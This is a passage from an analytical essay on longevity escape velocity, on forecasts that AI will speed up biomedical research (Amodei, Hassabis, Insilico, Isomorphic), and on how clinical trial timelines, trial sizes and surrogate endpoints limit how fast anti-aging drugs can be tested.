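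An early arrival would therefore not save everyone alive at the time. Most people who die are already old, so many whose deaths the first therapies postponed would still die before later therapies could help them. A delay would also prevent some younger people from reaching escape velocity. In the example, starting therapies a year later would lower the chance of living another century after they began from 25% to about 21% for someone who would have been 70 at the original start date, and from 78% to 76% for someone who would have been 50.

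### Forecasts and what has happened so far

In 2004, de Grey thought that effective rejuvenation therapies for humans were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. In 2006, he said there was a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years if funding was good. He was more confident about mice, and in 2004 he saw a high probability that, with funding of perhaps $100 million a year, researchers could by 2014 triple the remaining lifespan of mice first treated at two-thirds of their normal lifespan. In a more recent talk, *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, he was still presenting experiments with combinations of therapies aimed at that goal.

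The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has given more specific dates. According to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he said in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which did not happen. In June 2026, The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* reported his prediction that humanity would reach escape velocity by 2032. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, found scientists intrigued but far from convinced. In November, Oleksandr Haidamashko (2026) reported for the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal that Kurzweil expected that by 2029 medicine would give back more time than people lose.

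| Forecast | Made in | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey: remaining life of middle-aged mice tripled | 2004 | 2014, if funded | Missed |
| Kurzweil: technology able to make him biologically 40 | 2009 | 2024 | Missed |
| De Grey: even odds of escape velocity | 2006 | 2031–36, if funded | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: escape velocity | 2026 | 2029 or 2032 | Not yet due |

De Grey's forecasts are hard to judge because he made them conditional on funding. Kurzweil did not make his conditional on funding, and the one whose date has passed was wrong.

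Kurzweil also claims that research already gives people back about four months for each year they live. The historical rate is lower. In 2002, Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about three months a year since 1840, as *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) recounts. Even if four months were right, progress would have to triple to reach escape velocity by 2029. Skeptics have made bad forecasts too, and Oeppen and Vaupel found that life expectancy had exceeded every predicted upper limit within five years.

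More recent gains in life expectancy have mostly been slower. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* dates the slowdown in high-income countries to 2011, well before Covid. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* finds that many of these countries returned to the same stalled trend after the pandemic. It links this partly to government austerity, which better treatments for aging would not remove.

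Andrade and colleagues studied cohort life expectancy, the average length of life of people born in a given year. Unlike the usual figure for a calendar year, it measures actual lives, but researchers have to forecast death rates for people who are still alive. In 23 rich countries, people born in 1900 lived to 62 on average and those born in 1938 to about 80, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025). In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the study's six forecasting methods predict gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none predicts an average of 100 for any of those birth years.

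Some of these methods tend to predict lives that are too short, as Andrade and colleagues found when they applied five of them to people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans were already known. But the errors were smaller than the slowdown in life expectancy gains that the methods now predict. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy in Switzerland would rise by 0.32 years with each successive birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier generations.

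This slowdown is limited evidence about treatments for aging, because in the Swiss figures 70% of it comes from ages under 20 and only 5% from ages over 60. Lower death rates after 60 added 0.11 years to life expectancy for each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938, and they are forecast to add 0.09 for later generations. Progress against deaths in old age has therefore barely slowed, but it was never close to a year per year. The American pattern is similar. Life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, but *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* finds that gains from age 65 onward were quite slow and probably getting slower.

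*Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (2026) disputes how researchers usually measure the slowdown. It points out that the line of record life expectancy can flatten for two reasons, with different implications for future lifespans, and examines year-to-year gains instead. This may change the prospects for ordinary progress, but past gains would still fall far short of escape velocity, which would require new kinds of treatment.

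### Whether the successes must continue

The main objection to longevity escape velocity is that it assumes research will keep producing better therapies. A rocket at escape velocity will leave the Earth even if its engines shut down, but a patient whose therapies leave some damage unrepaired will need better ones later. If research stalls for a few decades, the patient's risk of death will start to rise again. Even several years of rapid gains in life expectancy would not show that the gains would continue.

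De Grey replies that only the first therapies need to be available when a patient is treated, because they give researchers time to develop the next ones. He argued in 2004 that researchers could keep improving repair therapies without further conceptual breakthroughs, and that once they reached escape velocity, work on rejuvenation would remain intense forever. If the necessary rate of improvement also declines, later researchers could make progress more slowly.

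The reply explains why nobody has to solve all of aging at once, but it does not show that the later therapies would arrive in time. Researchers will probably repair the easiest kinds of damage first, and the rest could be much harder, such as the loss of brain cells to mutations. De Grey himself observed in 2006 that technologies sometimes stop advancing when people lose interest. His example was aviation, which progressed from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners but never produced flying cars. People seem less likely to lose interest when their lives depend on the next advance. The more serious worry is that the remaining problems could be too hard to solve quickly, even with more researchers, human or AI.

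The objection matters much more for claims about living for centuries than for deaths postponed in the first decades. In the worked example, even if no later therapy arrived, 76% of 70-year-olds would survive the 20 years after the first treatment, compared with 21% without the treatment.

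## How much AI could speed up biomedical research

The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the 2025 book chapter with the same title). Amodei predicts that AI will give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory robots. A company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

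### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei thinks such systems would make a meaningful difference but would not solve everything within days, because building things and running experiments takes time. He asks what else research needs, and how scarce those things would become once intelligence was plentiful. In biology, he thinks the main limits are the speed of biological processes in cells and animals, a shortage of good data, and the complexity of living things. Clinical trials add legal and bureaucratic limits.

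The argument for a tenfold speed-up has four steps:

1. About one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.
3. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.
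4. The rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

Ten major discoveries a year would add up to 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years, which would otherwise take human biologists 50 to 100 years. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and too many would have to succeed on the first try.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This is decent evidence that good ideas are scarce, but weaker evidence for the number ten. Scientists who make several discoveries often have the best laboratories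 too, and people are more likely to remember neglected projects that succeeded than ones that failed.

CRISPR also shows how long the later steps can take. Researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. An earlier insight would have started those eleven years sooner but would not necessarily have shortened them.

Some of Amodei's medical predictions go further than the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and thinks AI could reduce them by 95% or more. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. He also predicts that the human lifespan will double to 150, partly because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, so it is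 weak evidence about aging. He adds that even if medicine doubled the lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then.

### What Amodei and Hassabis have said since

In 2024, Amodei described an aggressive timeline in which most diseases would be defeated in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, he gave 5 to 10 years, which leads to the same dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, another 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also take considerably longer.

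Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold and runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company owned mainly by Google's parent, Alphabet. He believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient" (Fortune, 2026). The gain in speed could be much smaller, since a company could spend far less on failed compounds and still wait years for a trial. According to the news site Hvylya, Hassabis expects a complete drug design engine within five to ten years and considers clinical trials and regulation the harder problem.

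In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a set of messages to staff that he and Pichai published, he described AGI as "close at hand" and hoped that AI would "finally cure diseases like cancer". He and Amodei both know the technology well, but they also run companies that would profit if investors believed these forecasts.

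### Choosing targets and designing molecules

Developing a drug usually involves choosing a target, designing a molecule, and testing it in cells and animals and then in people. The target is something in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is supposed to act on. By late 2026, AI had made the clearest difference in designing molecules.

Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. The company's software identified an enzyme called TNIK as a likely contributor to the scarring, and generative AI designed a molecule to block it. It took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

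Insilico says that it now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry (*AI Meets IPF*), which would make it 2.3 to 3.7 times as fast. The comparison is the company's own, and part of the difference could come from choosing easier projects.

The design tools are still improving. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, but a drug designer also needs to know how a small molecule will fit into a protein. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting that fit. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline.

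It is much harder to tell whether AI chooses good targets. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still do nothing for patients if the target doesn't cause their disease. Andrei Georgescu, who runs the biotechnology company Vivodyne, explains in The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* that researchers often look for targets by comparing the genes of people with and without a disease. These comparisons find genes and markers associated with the disease, but don't show which of them cause it. Better software for finding patterns may just find more associations.

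Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug failed to advance beyond an early trial. Most drugs fail, so this one failure is weak evidence about how much AI can improve drug development.

### Laboratory and animal work

AI has begun to design and direct experiments as well as analyze their results. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a specialized language model had redesigned two of the proteins used in partial reprogramming, an experimental method for making cells younger. In cell cultures, the new versions produced more than 50 times higher levels of reprogramming markers than the natural proteins did.

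In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the system had reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%.

These experiments suit AI well because each round produces results within hours or days. Animal experiments take longer. Even if an AI system designed a better reprogramming therapy overnight, researchers would need two or three years to find out whether it made mice live longer.

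Isomorphic's progress has been slower than its leaders hoped. Alphabet founded the company in 2021, and Hassabis had pledged to begin human trials by the end of 2025. In July 2025, Colin Murdoch, then its president, told Fortune (2025) that trials were close. None had begun by January 2026, and Hassabis then hoped to start by the end of that year. Max Jaderberg, Murdoch's successor, called real laboratory work "humbling" that January. On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and good preclinical results, but was still moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials". The company may have chosen unusually difficult diseases, but after five years, one of the strongest teams in the field had not yet produced a drug ready for human trials.

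### Results in patients

Rentosertib has gone further. After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested it for 12 weeks in a phase 2a study, an early trial in 71 patients meant mainly to check safety. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. Across the three schedules, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

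The encouraging result was that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). It fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 who took the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6 ml). The difference is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation gives it a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 250 ml, so it could have been due to chance. Having three groups take the drug also made it more likely that one would do well by luck. The medical news outlet AJMC reports that the investigators found the data on quality of life largely inconclusive.

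McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, thinks this study settled whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule. The study showed that AI can help produce a molecule that people can take, but it was too small to establish that blocking TNIK helps patients. Insilico's phase 3 trial should provide better evidence. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 centers in China and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks.

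Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose, so the trial can't finish before September 2027, and it will take longer if enrollment is slow. Fifteen months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results and that first dose, almost as long as the search from target to candidate took.

Insilico has also assessed the drug's effect on aging with six aging clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from proteins (*Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal*, 2026). A clock reading is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for illness or death in a trial. Nobody yet knows whether people live longer when a drug lowers their age on these clocks. Amodei thinks the most important thing aging research needs may be a marker that stays reliable when researchers try to improve its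 readings.

Results from many drugs are more informative than any single trial. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in each phase of testing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's figures for drugs in general.

| Phase | All drugs that move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | about 70% | 80–90% |
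| 2: first signs of benefit | about 33% | about 40% |
| 3: large trials | 25–30% | too few to judge |

The high success rate in phase 1 suggests that AI is good at designing molecules with acceptable safety and suitable chemical properties. The advantage in phase 2, where drugs often fail because they don't help patients, is small and is based on only about ten drugs. Bilodeau likewise warns that the early advantage might not last.

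If AI-discovered drugs did no better than others in phase 3, about 9 in 100 would pass all three phases, compared with about 6 in 100 for drugs in general. That would make research about one and a half times as productive for the same number of trials, which is a valuable improvement but far less than tenfold.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and companies have no agreed standard for using the label. These results come from systems much weaker than the ones Amodei has in mind. Work on most drugs now in late trials began years ago with older software, so trial results will always lag behind current AI capabilities.

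### The shortage of biological data

AI has recently solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that it can reason at the level of the best human experts. But solving those problems didn't require experiments on cells, animals or patients, and a computer can check a proof. Biomedical research needs such experiments, which take time, because a promising idea about aging may be wrong for reasons that reasoning alone can't reveal.

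Skeptics about AI and aging argue that biology lacks the data and quick feedback available in the fields where AI has advanced fastest. Language models learned from billions of examples of text, and people could judge their answers in seconds. No comparable dataset describes what happens in human bodies at the molecular level across ages, ancestries and diseases. Privacy rules make such data hard to gather, and scientific papers are a poor substitute. Feedback is also slow, because a treatment's side effects may take years or decades to appear.

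AlphaFold is evidence for both sides of this dispute. It solved a problem that biologists had failed to solve for 50 years, which suggests that AI can find patterns people miss. But it learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no comparable dataset exists for most questions about aging.

Amodei responds that he expects AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, while skeptics picture it as a tool for analyzing existing data. It would choose more informative experiments, learn more from each one, and invent instruments that produce better data. Genome sequencing is a good precedent. Its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades, which has made once-scarce data abundant. If AI could invent more tools like this, the shortage of data would matter less each year.

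AI seems able to speed up the collection of data from molecules and cells, where researchers can run many experiments at once. AI could also test ideas in worms, which live for only a few weeks, but the gene silencing that nearly doubles a worm's lifespan has no known equivalent in people. Data on long-term effects in humans are the hardest to get faster, because researchers must wait ten years to observe a drug's effects after ten years.

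An accurate simulation of the body would remove much of the waiting in biomedical research. In *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, Chinen recalls Hassabis saying that researchers could simulate a full cell within five years. Chinen is skeptical because current simulations handle only tiny problems and depend on many earlier laboratory experiments. A cell contains millions or billions of interacting molecules, and simulating one would still be far from simulating a person. Chinen would change his mind if a simulation could accurately predict what new drugs do to the molecules in a living body.

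Laboratories can also gather some of the missing data during a delay in AI, which would lower the pass-through.

### How the slowest stage limits the whole

Suppose a project takes ten years, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take five years, so it would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI can speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, then

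overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If half the work takes as long as before, making the other half ten times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.8, and making it 1,000 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of just under 2. The difference between Amodei's factor of ten and Hassabis's 1,000 would then hardly matter. For a project to become ten times as fast, the stages that AI can't speed up must take no more than a tenth of the project's original time.

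Bilodeau writes that developing a drug can take up to 15 years. The table splits these years among the four stages using assumed lengths. In the table, AI makes choosing a target and designing a molecule ten times as fast, and laboratory and animal work twice as fast. The last three columns differ only in the length of human testing.

| Stage | Without AI | AI, testing unchanged | AI, testing halved | AI, testing in one year |
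|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 2 years | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Designing a molecule | 3 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Laboratory and animal work | 2 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human testing | 8 years | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15 years** | **9.5** | **5.5** | **2.5** |
| **Speed-up** | | **1.6 times** | **2.7 times** | **6 times** |

The speedups that companies report today would have a smaller effect. Insilico says it gets to the point of choosing a candidate about three times as fast as usual. If AI sped up everything before human testing by that much, the total would fall from 15 years to a little over 10. Marshall's estimate of five years saved gives almost the same result. Nathan Price, who studies aging at the Buck Institute, told The Scientist that AI is rapidly improving researchers' ability to search the literature and personalize treatment, but not their ability to carry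 out safety trials.

Amodei's forecast is compatible with these numbers because his factor of ten refers to the rate of discoveries, not the time each drug takes to develop. With ten times as many projects running at once, ten times as many drugs could reach patients each year, even if each took almost as long as before. The first of these drugs would still have to pass through every stage, and companies would need enough laboratories, money and volunteers for ten times as many trials.

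Parallel work helps less when researchers must learn from one treatment before designing the next. Suppose a therapy for aging needs three rounds of human testing, each building on the last. If each round takes one year, which is roughly what Amodei thinks is possible for a drug that works very well, the therapy could be ready in a little over three years. If each round takes five years, the therapy would take at least 15 years, no matter how many AI scientists worked on it.

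## How long clinical testing would still take

New drugs spent a median of 10 years in human testing in 2025, compared with 8.9 in 2024 and 9.7 in 2023, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an executive of IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. The earlier table of a 15-year drug project allowed eight years for this stage. If it took ten years instead, AI that sped up only the work before human testing would make the whole project about 1.5 times as fast.

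A company first needs permission to test a new compound in people. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, they look for early evidence that the drug helps patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. If the results are good, the company submits them to a regulator such as the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that succeeded at each stage from 2014 to 2023.

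| Stage | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 92% |
| **All four** | **6.7%** |

About one drug in 15 gets through clinical testing. The FDA's general figures, given earlier, show more of the failures in phase 3 and fewer in phase 1, but give nearly the same overall success rate. BIO, an American trade group for biotechnology companies, found a success rate of 7.9% for 2011–2020 and an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval.

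The Phase 1 success rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, partly because companies now measure biological markers early and drop drugs that aren't having the intended effect. But AI-enabled programs at small companies had a 75% success rate over the latest three years, according to IQVIA (2026).

Failures take time as well as money. Suppose a company tests one candidate after another, and each failure takes four years. At a success rate of 6.7%, it should expect about 14 failures, or 56 years, before a success. At 50%, it should expect one failure, or four years. Companies test many candidates at once, so better drugs would save far less time than this, but they would still bring the first effective treatment sooner, even if every trial took as long as before.

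### Waiting for people and waiting for effects

Tasks unrelated to biology, such as enrolling patients, take up much of the ten years. Enrollment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. At that rate, enrollment alone would take about four years for a drug that went through three trials in a row.

Drugs also sit idle between trials while companies analyze results, decide whether to continue, raise money and sign contracts with hospitals. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Regulators were trying to speed up their own work at the time, and the total still rose. (IQVIA sells services meant to shorten such delays, so it has a reason to emphasize them.)

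A determined government could remove most of this waiting, but not the time a drug takes to show its effects. For a treatment meant to lengthen life, the effect is a difference in the number of deaths.

### How many deaths a trial needs

To find out whether a drug makes people live longer, researchers randomly give it to half of a group, give the other half a placebo, and count the deaths. The hazard ratio, or HR, is the death rate in the drug group divided by the death rate in the placebo group. An HR of 0.8 means the death rate is 20% lower in the drug group.

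Even if the drug does nothing, chance will move the measured ratio away from 1. With *D* deaths in total, split roughly evenly, the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about 2/√*D*. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, so they look for a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They usually also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which takes another 0.84. The true effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

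|ln HR| = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√*D*,

and solving for the number of deaths gives

*D* = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)².

This formula does not include the number of participants, so enrolling more people helps only because more of them die in a given time. The table assumes that 2% of untreated people die each year, that everyone starts at once, and that the drug works fully from the first day.

| Fall in death rate | HR | Deaths needed | Time with 3,000 people | People needed to finish in one year |
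|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,825 | not feasible | 150,000 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 13 years | 35,000 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 247 | 5 years | 15,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66 | 1.5 years | 4,400 |

By the eight-year rule, a treatment that made people biologically eight years younger would halve their death rate. A trial with 3,000 people could show in about a year and a half that it worked. A drug that lowered death rates by 20% would still save millions of lives a year if everyone took it, but a trial of the same size would need more than a decade to show that it worked.

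Researchers can also save time by enrolling older people. About 85 years of age, Japanese men die at a rate of 10% a year, and a trial of 3,000 people with that death rate would need about two and a half years to detect a 20% reduction in it. The result would be less useful for deciding whether to take the drug at 50.

Drugs that slow aging are much harder to test, because they have almost no effect on the death rate at first. If a drug halves the speed of aging, the death rate is only about 4% lower after a year. A trial with 3,000 people would take a little over nine years, even allowing for the participants' rising risk of death. Finishing in one year would require more than three million participants.

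Trials can also miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. If none of *n* people on a drug has a particular side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With 1,500 people on the drug, that is 1 in 500. A larger trial can detect rarer side effects, but if a therapy causes cancer after ten years, a one-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

Treatments that make cells young again could plausibly cause cancer. *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (Kim and Burch, 2026) describes how the company Geron once hoped to extend the life of cells with telomerase, an enzyme that lets them keep dividing. Roughly 90% of human cancers use the same enzyme, and Geron eventually developed a drug that blocks it.

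### Amodei's one-year trials

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, perhaps taking a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes time no matter how good the drug is. Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, thinks that the biggest barriers to progress are rarely a lack of intelligence. She compares trials to housing in London, where people have known how to build homes for centuries but planning rules prevent them from building enough.

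Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model, rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so a phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Better predictions about which drugs work have not made these trials cheap enough for companies to run.

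The formula for trial size supports Amodei more than Teslo allows. A larger effect shortens a drug's trial, though confidence in the drug does not. A trial of a drug that prevented 80% of fractures would need only about a tenth as many fractures to show that it works as a trial of one that prevented 40%. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't consider this a general solution.

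She is right about the rest of the process. Recruitment alone now takes longer than Amodei's one-year figure, and most drugs go through several trials. A year seems possible for the decisive trial of a very powerful treatment, but too short for all of human testing under current rules.

Teslo also argues that slow trials would hold back the AI itself. Early trials are the main source of the human data that these systems lack. If early trials stay slow, the success rate may never get close enough to 100% for later trials to become a formality.

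Long trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumors. The FDA accepts quick substitute measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumors. Private companies invested 112% more in research on blood cancers, and each year cut from the time to market was associated with 7–23% more investment. If AI produces many good candidates for every disease, companies will therefore have a reason to test cancer drugs first and aging drugs later.

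### Trials of drugs against aging

The FDA does not recognize aging as a condition that a drug can treat, so a company has to test its drug against a particular disease. The physician Nir Barzilai designed a trial called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) to change this. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that millions of people already take. Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) reports that metformin's anti-inflammatory effects might protect against heart disease, cancer and cognitive decline. Researchers plan to give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes and follow them for six years.

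TAME is too small to measure an effect on deaths alone. If 2% of the untreated group died each year and metformin lowered the rate by 20%, researchers would see about 300 deaths in six years, about half the number they need. TAME therefore uses a composite endpoint, which counts the first time a person develops heart disease, cancer or dementia, or dies. If 5% of the untreated group had one of these events each year, the trial would reach the 630 events it needs in a little over five years.

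Composite endpoints can mislead. A drug might prevent many mild heart attacks but cause a few more deaths, and the combined count would make the drug look beneficial. Kim and Burch note that, for this reason, researchers should report the results for each component separately under reporting guidelines.

TAME has not started, although the FDA accepted its design in 2015. MedPath gives the estimated cost as $45–70 million. Metformin is off patent, so no company could recover that cost by selling the drug. Adam Neumann, the founder of WeWork, offered to fund the whole trial before his company collapsed. By 2019, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, Barzilai had secured much of the money but was still looking for the last part. The American Federation for Aging Research appeals for "visionary donors" on its official page, *The TAME Trial*. In September 2026, an interview with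 Barzilai in the Israeli newspaper Globes described his large trial as still waiting for funding.

If TAME had begun in 2016, researchers would probably have had results by about 2023. Metformin may well do nothing for healthy people, but the delay supports Teslo's argument because the trial lacked money, which more intelligence would not have supplied.

Researchers have completed one comparable trial, ASPREE, which tested whether a daily low dose of aspirin would help 19,000 healthy older people in Australia and the United States live longer without dementia or physical disability. It ran from 2010 to 2017, with a median follow-up of 4.7 years, and aspirin did not extend healthy life. Doctors had already prescribed aspirin for decades and knew a great deal about it, but they still needed a large trial to learn this.

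### Aging clocks as a substitute for deaths

A reliable surrogate endpoint would shorten trials more than any other change. The FDA approves cholesterol drugs because they lower LDL cholesterol, without waiting for a fall in heart attacks. It accepts this evidence because many earlier trials measured both LDL and heart attacks. If regulators trusted an aging clock in the same way, a trial that now takes 13 years might take one year.

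An aging clock might accurately predict which untreated people will die soon and still be a poor guide to whether a drug works. To rule this out, researchers need to show that the clock can distinguish treatments that lowered death rates in trials from those that didn't. They could start with stored blood from old trials of statins and blood pressure drugs. For treatments aimed at aging itself, they would probably need at least one long trial before they could rely on the clock.

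Research on drugs related to rapamycin shows how an early measurement can mislead. In a 2014 trial with 218 people aged 65 and over, everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved the antibody response to a flu vaccine by about 20%. In a second trial, with 264 older people, a combination that included everolimus appeared to reduce respiratory infections. These results seemed to justify a phase 3 trial, in which the company resTORbio tested a drug of the same kind. The drug had no benefit. The odds of respiratory illness were 1.07 times those on the placebo, a difference well within chance.

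Regulators can also take a long time to accept a good surrogate. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. The science was adequate, but the data were scattered among companies, and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that every competitor could use. For aging, there is no agreement yet on what to measure. Sherry Zhang of the Buck Institute told The Scientist that researchers need a standard definition of "healthspan", the healthy part of life, before they can decide how to measure it.

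Researchers could do this work during a delay in advanced AI. Suppose they would finish validating a clock in 2036 with or without the delay. Suppose also that, without the delay, AI would produce a therapy in 2033 that companies could not afford to test without the clock. If the delay moved the therapy to 2034, testing would still have to wait for the clock, so the therapy would reach patients little or no later. In the formula for extra deaths, the pass-through would be close to zero.

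### The first human trial of partial reprogramming

In January 2026, the FDA allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, the technique that doubled the remaining life of very old mice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor*). The therapy, ER-100, delivers three reprogramming genes to damaged nerve cells in the eye. On June 9, the company announced that the first patient had received it (Brueck, 2026, *The First-Ever Reverse-Aging Drug Was Just Injected Into a Human*).

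The trial will last five years and include about 18 people with diseases of the optic nerve, such as glaucoma. The company chose the eye partly because it is fairly self-contained, which should limit the harm if something goes wrong. Refractor's headline, *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, claims more than the evidence supports, because this phase is mainly meant to test whether the treatment is safe.

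A trial of this size can find only common problems. If a side effect occurred in one person in six, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the 18 patients had it. The trial could show that reprogramming is tolerable in one organ and perhaps that some patients see better, but not whether the method would rejuvenate a heart or a brain, or lengthen anyone's life. A treatment for the whole body would need its own trials, starting again with safety.

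### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

Regulators could let companies sell a drug while the decisive trial is still running. In the United States, the FDA already allows this for some animal drugs through conditional approval, which lets a company sell a drug before fully proving that it works. The approval lasts one year, and the company can renew it for up to four more. Congress created this route in 2004 for less common species and uses, and extended it in 2018 to serious conditions and unmet needs, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

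The company Loyal hopes to use conditional approval for LOY-002, a daily pill meant to extend the lives of dogs aged ten and over. LOY-002 would be the first drug the FDA has approved to extend life in any species. In February 2025, the FDA accepted that there was a reasonable expectation that the pill would work. Loyal (2026) announced in January that the agency had also accepted its safety data, which included more than 400 dogs. The remaining section of the application covers manufacturing, and dvm360's *Lifespan extension drug in development for senior dogs reaches a new milestone* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected year for the FDA to review it.

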